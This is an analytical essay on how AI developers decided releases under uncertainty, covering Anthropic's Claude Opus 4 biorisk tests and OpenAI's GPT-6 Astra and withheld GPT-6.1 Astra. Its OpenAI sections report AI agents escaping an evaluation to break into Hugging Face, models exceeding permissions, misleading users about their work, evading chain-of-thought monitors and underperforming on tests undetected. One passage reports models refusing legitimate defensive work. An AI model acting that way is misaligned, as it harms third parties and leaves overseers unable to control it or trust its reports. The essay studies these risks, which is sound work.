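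In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People without Claude averaged 25 per cent and people with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, an "uplift" of about 2.5 times. The table compares this and other results with Anthropic's cut-offs. It includes Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time under ASL-2.

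| Test | Anthropic's cut-offs | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in written plans | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Rules out below 0.5, rules in above 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Rules out below 0.5, rules in above 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | Concern from about 27 | 17 | 17 |

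Opus 4 scored above the rule-in threshold on one virology task and between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on the other. It did slightly worse than Anthropic's previous model on the knowledge questions. Deloitte's specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also saw errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

The uplift of 2.53 was within the acceptable limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the threshold out. That judgement seems right given how few participants there were. If the group without Claude had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, the uplift would have been 2.8.

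The comparison group averaged 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4, and no model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5. The trial could support a claim that Opus 4 was safe enough, but it could not have shown by that measure that the model was dangerous.

Sonnet 4 scored between the two cut-offs on both virology tasks, a range where Anthropic's scheme called for further evaluation. Anthropic still ruled out the threshold for Sonnet 4, citing its weaker results overall and a review by Deloitte. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how the company had reached its conclusion about Opus 4. Readers can't fully reconstruct the answer, because Anthropic states no formula for combining the results and withholds some cut-offs as too sensitive to publish. It says it shares the complete assessment with its outside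 testing partners.

### What the protections do

The main ASL-3 protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check what users ask and what Claude answers. They block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic was less concerned about single facts that anyone can look up, because its advisers thought that dangerous help would take many exchanges over a long period.

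Anthropic also reviews conversations afterwards, pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the classifiers when somebody finds one. Scientists with legitimate needs can apply for exemptions. About a hundred other security controls make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who had the weights could run Opus 4 without any classifiers.

Anthropic expected the first version of these safeguards to be imperfect. Testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, which the company said it knew how to fix. The classifiers also sometimes block harmless requests. The security controls are not designed to stop attackers working for a nation state or employees with privileged access.

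### When doubt is enough

A simple calculation shows why Anthropic could choose safeguards without knowing whether Opus 4 was dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, and *L* the expected loss from misuse if it has that ability and no extra safeguards. *L* already accounts for the fact that most users would never attempt an attack. Let *c* be the total burden of the safeguards, including the nuisance to honest users, and *r* the share of the loss they remove.

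Without safeguards, the expected loss is *pL*. With them, it is *c* + (1 − *r*)*pL*. The safeguards are therefore worth having if

*p* > *c*/(*rL*).

If *c* is 1, *r* is 0.8 and *L* is 200, the right-hand side is 1/160, or 0.625 per cent. These numbers are invented, but whenever the possible loss is much larger than the cost of the safeguards, a small probability is enough to justify them. Someone who thinks *p* is 2 per cent and someone who thinks it is 40 per cent should both want the safeguards.

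They may still disagree about releasing the model at all. Suppose that holding it back costs 5 in lost benefits.

| *p* | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 15% | 30 | 7 | 5 |

Releasing with safeguards is best if *p* is between 0.625 and 10 per cent, and holding back is best above that. If the evidence allows anything from 1 to 15 per cent, safeguards are better than an unprotected release at every admissible probability, but whether to release at all depends on the decision rule. E-admissibility permits both a protected release and no release. Under gamma-maximin, holding back is best because its worst expected loss is 5, compared with 7 for a protected release. Under minimax regret, a protected release is best because its largest regret is 2, compared with 3.6 for holding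 back.

Under its policy, Anthropic answered the second question by ruling out that the model had reached the next threshold, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes. It then argued that ASL-3 was strong enough for a model that might have reached the lower one. The case for release therefore depended heavily on *r*. If the safeguards remove only half the loss, they are still worth having once *p* exceeds 1 per cent, but release is the best option only up to a *p* of 4 per cent, instead of 10.

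A later disclosure shows how *r* can be lower than a company thinks, because even effective classifiers remove no risk from conversations they do not screen. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, between May 2025 and April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Webull reports that Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there could be similar gaps elsewhere.

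### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic hoped that more evidence would settle whether its models had crossed the threshold, but it still could not tell nine months later, when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but the results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either.

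This follows from how rule-out tests work. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, so a single length is a good test for ruling people out. But passing it doesn't show whether someone can swim the Channel. A test of virology questions that included images could no longer be used to rule models out even before Opus 4, because Anthropic's previous model had already beaten the experts' average of 22.1 per cent.

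The ambiguity did little to hinder Anthropic's decision about its own safeguards, because doubt was enough to justify them. It was a bigger problem for another purpose of the policy, which was to persuade governments and other developers to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it the evidence to do so, but it admitted that its uncertainty made a weak case. A government will reasonably want more than one company's inability to rule out a danger before it imposes costs on a whole industry.

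### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic said it had supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve the doubt, but that the results remained ambiguous. It did not name the trial. It was probably the one reported six days earlier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), though this is unconfirmed. The paper thanks four Anthropic employees for help with the study's design and operations, and Opus 4 was one of the models participants used. The paper does not list Anthropic as a funder, but it does list the Frontier Model Forum, a body that brings together the major AI developers.

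Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, while the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that used harmless materials to imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

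Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but with so few successes the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not exclude a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Taking the result to show that the models gave no help would be the mistake that Altman and Bland described in clinical trials.

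Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. When the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

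That interval lies below 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic had considered acceptable, so the trial is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that Opus 4 was below the threshold after all. The participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. Uplift in a laboratory also does not translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the study with only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

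Waiting for the trial would have delayed Anthropic's release of Opus 4 by nine months. The result could hardly have changed the decision about safeguards, since no result could have brought *p* below a fraction of a per cent, but a very large uplift might have changed the decision about release. Writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He recommends running such trials about twice a year and developing safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. He adds that this works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

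### What a failed test can show

A model that completes a dangerous task under realistic conditions can do the task, but one that fails may still be capable of it. The testers may have worded the request badly, given the model too little time or the wrong tools, or stopped too soon. Failing to find a capability is therefore usually weaker evidence than finding it.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A test for the ability comes back positive 60 per cent of the time if the model has it and 2 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A positive result raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50 to 97 per cent, because 0.3/(0.3 + 0.01) ≈ 0.97. A negative result lowers it only to 29 per cent, because 0.2/(0.2 + 0.49) ≈ 0.29.

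A model's failure on a better test is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. If the test revealed the ability in 95 per cent of the models that had it, a failure would lower the probability that the model has it to 5 per cent. To lower the probability below 0.625 per cent, where the safeguards stop being worthwhile, the test would have to catch more than 99 per cent of dangerous models. Repeating a test can add little information, because a badly worded request can fail in the same way every time.

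Evaluations can underestimate what a model can do. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models (Anthropic 2026). In 2025, the finished models scored higher on one virology task than the versions with safeguards removed that the company had used for testing. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving models more attempts, better tools and larger budgets, and by reporting how the scores change.

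Passing a test shows only that the model can do the task in that test, which may be much easier than the task that matters. The models in the laboratory trial did very well on written biology tests, yet they often gave participants wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use. A good test can establish that a model has a particular skill, and repeated failures on well-designed tests can make it unlikely that the model has that skill. Neither result measures how likely somebody is to cause a catastrophe with the model, which also depends on the user, the safeguards and the steps no one tested.

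### Harder thresholds for later models

In February 2026 Anthropic had the same difficulty with another threshold in its policy, this one for AI research. A model would reach it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

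Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, above the rule-out limit of 0.6, so that test could no longer rule out dangerous capability. Anthropic also relied on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff, none of whom thought the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They may well have been right, since they had used the model and could describe what it lacked, such as the ability to manage a vague week-long task. But they were colleagues with similar experience, so their answers could not be counted as 16 independent tests. Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent.

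Much as it had with Opus 4, Anthropic took a step that the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. It published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Writing a report takes little effort compared with the possible loss, so even a small probability of that loss justifies it. But a report, unlike a classifier, does not itself prevent harm.

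In 2026 the company also redrew its two weapons thresholds, limiting them to chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns whether a model can substitute for the rare expertise needed to develop new weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed CB-1. About a year earlier, Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out such a danger from Claude Opus 4. By the time it assessed Mythos Preview, it had a year's experience with the classifiers.

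Doubt then arose about the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic concluded that a still later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not crossed it. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees that this is likely but finds the evidence thin. Most of the case rested on expert judgement, possibly from fewer than ten people, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, the human participants may have had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability.

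In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". Webull reports that the company later rated the risk from both known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about new ones. In September 2026, WDBO reported, Anthropic said that Opus 4 had been "well below" the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the question in May 2025 was about novices.

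### A company that grades its own tests

Anthropic writes its own thresholds, chooses the tests and interprets the results, and it loses money if it doesn't release a model. Applying stricter protections to Opus 4 went against that financial interest, but less than delaying the release would have. Anthropic also used outside experts for some of the testing and grading. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have run a trial of how much its model helped people plan such an attack. Judging only the companies that publish tests would give an advantage to companies that don't.

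Still, outside experts who grade a trial don't necessarily check what the company concludes from it. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's biological and chemical risks, although it had shown a similar version to outsiders who assessed other risks. An earlier review shows that such a check can matter. Anthropic had rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. METR's reviewers, who had access to some unpublished material, concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating. Their conclusion was about Anthropic's argument, so the risk may still have been very low.

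Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires external review of its risk reports in certain circumstances. In April 2026 the company authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. These changes would help most if reviewers saw the evidence before a release, because a later review can lead to tighter safeguards but can't undo what users have already learned from the model.

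Critics also accused Anthropic of changing its commitments just before it launched Opus 4. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and said it would keep strengthening its protection against insiders. But the standard now excluded employees who could obtain access to the systems that process the weights, which made it significantly easier to meet.

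*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* also charged that the company had broken a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, before it trained an ASL-3 model. An Anthropic employee replied that this was false, because the policy specified the ASL-4 capability thresholds and the company had tested Opus 4 against them. The thresholds existed, but in February 2026 Anthropic itself described the higher safety levels as largely undefined, and said it had deliberately left them so until it knew more about what such models could do.

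On 26 May 2026, two days before publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. Revising a threshold can be sensible, since early definitions are often poor, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic made the change because it was an improvement or because it was convenient. Anthropic could remove much of the suspicion by assessing its next model against both wordings and publishing both results.

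## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one model released, its successor withheld

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had crossed such a threshold. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model had behaved in tests.

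The threshold was for "Critical" cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal safety policy. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

### What OpenAI did between August and November

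In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). It says Astra took no part.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet new security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run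 remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model with limits on advanced cybersecurity work. At first it gave full access only to a small group of testers. Forlini reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

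OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI made its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra eight days later. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after using its own agents to look for ways out of its training systems and fixing the flaws they found.

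GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had tighter limits on risky cybersecurity requests, as ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports. Because of the cancellation, users waited about seven weeks for a better model. OpenAI may also have kept some of the work on GPT-6.1, because it could use the model's base for further training, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

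Outside evidence on whether Astra had crossed the threshold was mixed at first. Both of OpenAI's conditions mention hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that Astra had taken control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. Even so, the result makes it more likely that OpenAI was right to apply the Critical level in September without waiting for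 every tester to agree.

### Five options and their risks

OpenAI had at least five options at each step, and none was free of risk.

| Option | Main risks |
|---|---|
| Full release | Attackers use the model to find and exploit flaws |
| Restricted release | Some misuse gets past the safeguards, which also block some legitimate work |
| Internal use only | The model does harm from inside the company, and most defenders go without it |
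| Delay | Defenders wait longer, and research slows down |
| Cancellation | Users lose whatever the new model does better |

The attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, so restricting a model to internal use is not necessarily the cautious choice. The company now distinguishes between people misusing a model and a model taking unauthorised actions by itself. It acknowledges that the second danger exists whether or not it releases the model, so it also monitors internal use. In August it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

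Withholding a model also hurts people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI conceded its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work to fix vulnerabilities. For example, when Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the July attack, they refused to help, and the company turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. Forlini notes that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so it has a financial interest in emphasising this harm.

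Defenders can get some of the benefit without a release. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. In October the company disclosed a flaw it had found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing its own defences. However, a developer working alone can't inspect every hospital's or bank's network, so reporting flaws only partly replaces giving defenders the model.

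OpenAI's restrictions on Astra depend on both the request and the user. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, and trusted defenders can do more than other users.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI chose difficult requests for the test, but the calculation shows why the company also uses separate classifiers and reviews accounts instead of relying on refusals alone.

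### What OpenAI's release test requires

OpenAI said it released Astra because it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This is weaker than certifying that the model is safe, or claiming that the risk is low enough on every reading of the evidence. The announcement gave no figure for how much risk would be too much, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra passed comfortably or only just.

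The test also applies to the model together with its safeguards, so a model above the Critical threshold can pass. Crossing the threshold means that a model could do great harm if nothing stopped it, which doesn't show that releasing it with safeguards is unsafe.

The wording leaves some doubt about what OpenAI weighed the risk against. Withholding the model would minimise the risk from a release, so "sufficiently" must allow some risk in exchange for something else, presumably the benefit to users and defenders. But benefits aren't part of the test as worded. Two people could accept the same estimate of the risk and disagree about whether Astra passed, because one thinks defenders need it more.

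On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. The card also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to, and it could also deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it.

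In most of these tests, OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra does so uninstructed. They do weaken other evidence about Astra, such as poor scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because the model could have produced those scores deliberately.

### Two tests that point in opposite directions

OpenAI's safeguards against unauthorised actions are a second line of defence, behind the model's own tendency to stay within the limits people set for it. Two findings about that tendency conflict.

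After the July attack, OpenAI built a decoy test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong. Each task had an off-limits target nearby, which a model could go after instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach such targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 48 per cent instead of 56 for what seems to be the same test, which makes little difference to the comparison.)

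AISI tested Astra before its release and published the results on 28 September, the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. AISI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a security task in a simulated environment where some of the software was out of scope. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack, an attack on software that other programs depend on, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

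| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The hardest problems from a hacking evaluation | A security test with some targets out of scope |
| What counts as a failure | Any attempt on an off-limits target | A completed attack on out-of-scope software |
| Safeguards | Not allowed to intervene | Cyber classifiers switched off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

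Suppose the safety standard required Astra to be no more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack things it had been told to leave alone. Astra meets that standard if the decoy test is a better guide than AISI's simulations but fails it if the simulations are better, so its safety is undecided in the sense used so far.

Some of the conflict may come from counting completed attacks, which require both willingness and ability. If two models each attempt an attack in 40 per cent of runs, but one succeeds in three quarters of its attempts and the other in a sixth, the first completes attacks in 30 per cent of runs and the second in about 7 per cent. Astra is much better at hacking, so its higher completion rate doesn't by itself show that it was more willing to attack. Ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned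 attack activity more often than the older models.

Astra's behaviour also depended on its instructions. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on outside targets, but only occasionally. It also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, but Astra sometimes treated this as approval and went ahead, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

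Either test may have failed to show how Astra behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. AISI considers this the main limitation of its own results. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same complaint about the decoy test, pointing out that in at least half of the runs, Astra's written reasoning mentioned how it would be graded. It also argues that the largest improvements came in situations resembling the July attack, while improvement in more realistic work was much smaller.

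OpenAI's own figures support that last point. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, while flags for less serious misbehaviour were almost equally common for the two models. Halving the serious cases is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than a fall from 56 per cent to zero.

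The post goes too far in concluding that OpenAI had trained away known failures without changing the model's underlying tendencies, and that the pattern is hard to explain in any other way. Training aimed at one kind of failure could also reduce others by a smaller amount, which would produce the same pattern. Part of the argument is also hard to test, because the post treats Astra's reasoning about grading as a bad sign and suggests that silence about grading may be deliberate concealment. One of its examples favours Astra, which the evaluator Apollo Research caught falsifying data labels in 0.17 per cent of cases, compared with 0.36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

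Even if Astra had made no attempt in 300 decoy tests, the rule of three implies that its true rate could still have been about 1 per cent. At that rate, it would make about 10,000 attempts if users gave it a million such tasks.

Neither test measures the risk of the version that OpenAI released, because neither allowed all the safeguards to work. OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block the behaviour AISI saw. Tests without safeguards still matter in practice, because OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. AISI thinks Astra might attempt similar actions outside a simulation, and warns that monitoring may become less reliable as models improve.

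### What GPT-6.1 Astra did worse, and better

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within the scope and permissions it had been given, or in how it told users about the work it had done. According to Origo, the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission and was more likely to mislead people about what it had and hadn't done.

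Jain said the model was also less lazy than earlier models, meaning that it kept working when it met an obstacle, and described a trade-off between this and staying within scope. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but an agent that never gives up may try to bypass restrictions that somebody set on purpose. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reports that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without help.

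The model's two failures are worse together than either would be alone. If an agent exceeds its permissions in 2 per cent of tasks, and its reports let users catch nine in ten of these breaches, then a breach goes unnoticed in 0.2 per cent of tasks. If the agent exceeds its permissions in 3 per cent of tasks and users catch only seven in ten breaches, one goes unnoticed in 0.9 per cent of tasks. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two moderate declines can more than quadruple the rate of unnoticed breaches.

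GPT-6 Astra stayed in use although nobody had certified it either. OpenAI's two decisions are easier to reconcile given what people would have used instead. In early September the alternative to Astra was GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model that had done much worse in OpenAI's decoy test. Later that month the alternative to GPT-6.1 was Astra, which was nearly as new and, by OpenAI's account, better behaved. Withholding GPT-6.1 therefore deprived users of much less than withholding Astra would have.

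### Which decision rules fit both decisions

OpenAI's decisions as a whole fit neither a rule that stops everything not shown to be safe nor a rule that allows everything not shown to be unsafe. The first would explain why OpenAI slowed its work in August and withheld GPT-6.1, but not why it released GPT-6 Astra. The second would explain the release, but the August slowdown began when OpenAI merely could not rule out Critical capability.

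Rules that compare losses do better. The following figures are invented, except for two ratios based on test results. On the favourable reading, Astra does half as much harm as GPT-5.6 Sol, in line with the serious flags in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks. On the unfavourable reading, it does 4.6 times as much, the ratio between the two models in AISI's simulations (29.2 divided by 6.3). Nobody has shown that real harm would follow either ratio.

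Suppose that GPT-5.6 Sol does harm of 2 and that GPT-6 Astra would bring extra benefits worth 6. GPT-6.1 Astra would add benefits worth another 1, but would do 1.5 times as much harm as GPT-6 Astra. The loss from each choice is the harm it does plus the benefits it gives up.

| Decision | Choice | Loss on the favourable reading | Loss on the unfavourable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Keep GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 8 |
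| 3 September | Release Astra | 1 | 9.2 |
| 28 September | Keep Astra | 2 | 10.2 |
| 28 September | Release GPT-6.1 | 1.5 | 13.8 |

Someone minimising expected loss would release GPT-6 Astra if the probability of the unfavourable reading was below about 85 per cent, and would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra if that probability was above about 12 per cent. Any probability between about 12 and 85 per cent therefore supports both of OpenAI's decisions, without OpenAI needing a precise estimate or more caution at the later date.

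Minimax regret also fits OpenAI's choices. Keeping GPT-5.6 Sol could turn out worse than releasing GPT-6 Astra by as much as 7, while releasing GPT-6 Astra could turn out worse by at most 1.2. For GPT-6.1 Astra, withholding has the smaller maximum regret, 0.5 against 3.6 for releasing. If no probability can be ruled out, Gamma-maximin would favor withholding both models, since the worst case is worse if GPT-6 Astra is released (9.2 against 8). It would favor releasing GPT-6 Astra only if the model's extra benefits were worth more than 7.2. E-admissibility would permit all four choices, so it can't explain why OpenAI made the ones it did.

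Jain's remark about a bar suggests a simpler rule, which is to release a model only if it reaches a fixed standard of behaviour. Another rule would require each model to be no worse than the one before. Origo reports that some safety measures got worse again with GPT-6.1, which would count against that model under this second rule. But OpenAI can't have applied the rule strictly to every measure, because it released GPT-6 Astra even though that model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. This rule also sets a low standard whenever the previous model was bad.

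The public record does not show which of these rules OpenAI used, or whether it used any formal rule. Several of them fit its decisions, but OpenAI could also have reached the same decisions without comparing losses. It may also have considered other factors, such as the attention a new incident would have attracted while training was on hold.

Whatever the rule, keeping Astra in use was also a decision, and the fact that it was already in use was not enough to justify it. If releasing Astra was right because it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol, then new evidence that it was worse, such as AISI's results, is a reason to withdraw it. In the invented example, leaving aside the disruption to users, those results would justify going back to the older model if they raised the probability of the unfavourable reading above 85 per cent. One set of simulations, with unclear instructions and safeguards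 switched off, probably shouldn't raise it that far.

### Safety cases

Writing down the whole argument for such a decision can make it easier to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose unacceptable risk.

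A safety case for Astra might start from the claim that a restricted release poses no unacceptable risk of severe cyber harm. To support this, OpenAI would have to argue that attackers can't get enough help from the model to cause such harm, and that the model won't cause serious harm on its own. It might support the latter with Astra's good behaviour in tests and with monitors that stop the model if it misbehaves. Reviewers could question each step and see how much of the case depends on it.

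For example, they might ask whether the two protections could fail together. Suppose the model misbehaves in one task in 100 and the monitors miss one in ten of those cases. If these failures are independent, misbehaviour goes unstopped in one task in 1,000. But a model that concealed its reasoning might both behave well in tests and get past monitors that read its reasoning. The monitors would then miss far more than a tenth of the misbehaviour, and the rate of unstopped misbehaviour could be close to one task in 100. OpenAI's findings about Astra's monitorability are directly relevant to whether this could happen.

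A safety case can state which readings of the evidence it rejects and why, so it doesn't have to show that a model is safe on all of them. OpenAI's release test does not require such a statement. The weakness of a safety case is that people can write a persuasive argument for a conclusion they have already reached. Thiokol's managers also had reasons for launching Challenger. A fixed limit and a reviewer who doesn't work for the developer would make it harder to justify a decision this way.

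A safety case can also come before training. One written only for release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because the models that attacked it were still being tested. OpenAI moved partway towards an earlier check in August, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It also said it now required stronger evidence of this throughout training.

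### Who checks OpenAI's assessment

OpenAI set the threshold, judged when Astra had crossed it and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Withholding GPT-6.1 shows that the company can reach an unwelcome conclusion about its own product, although it meant giving up fairly little. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if its only alternative were a much less capable model.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

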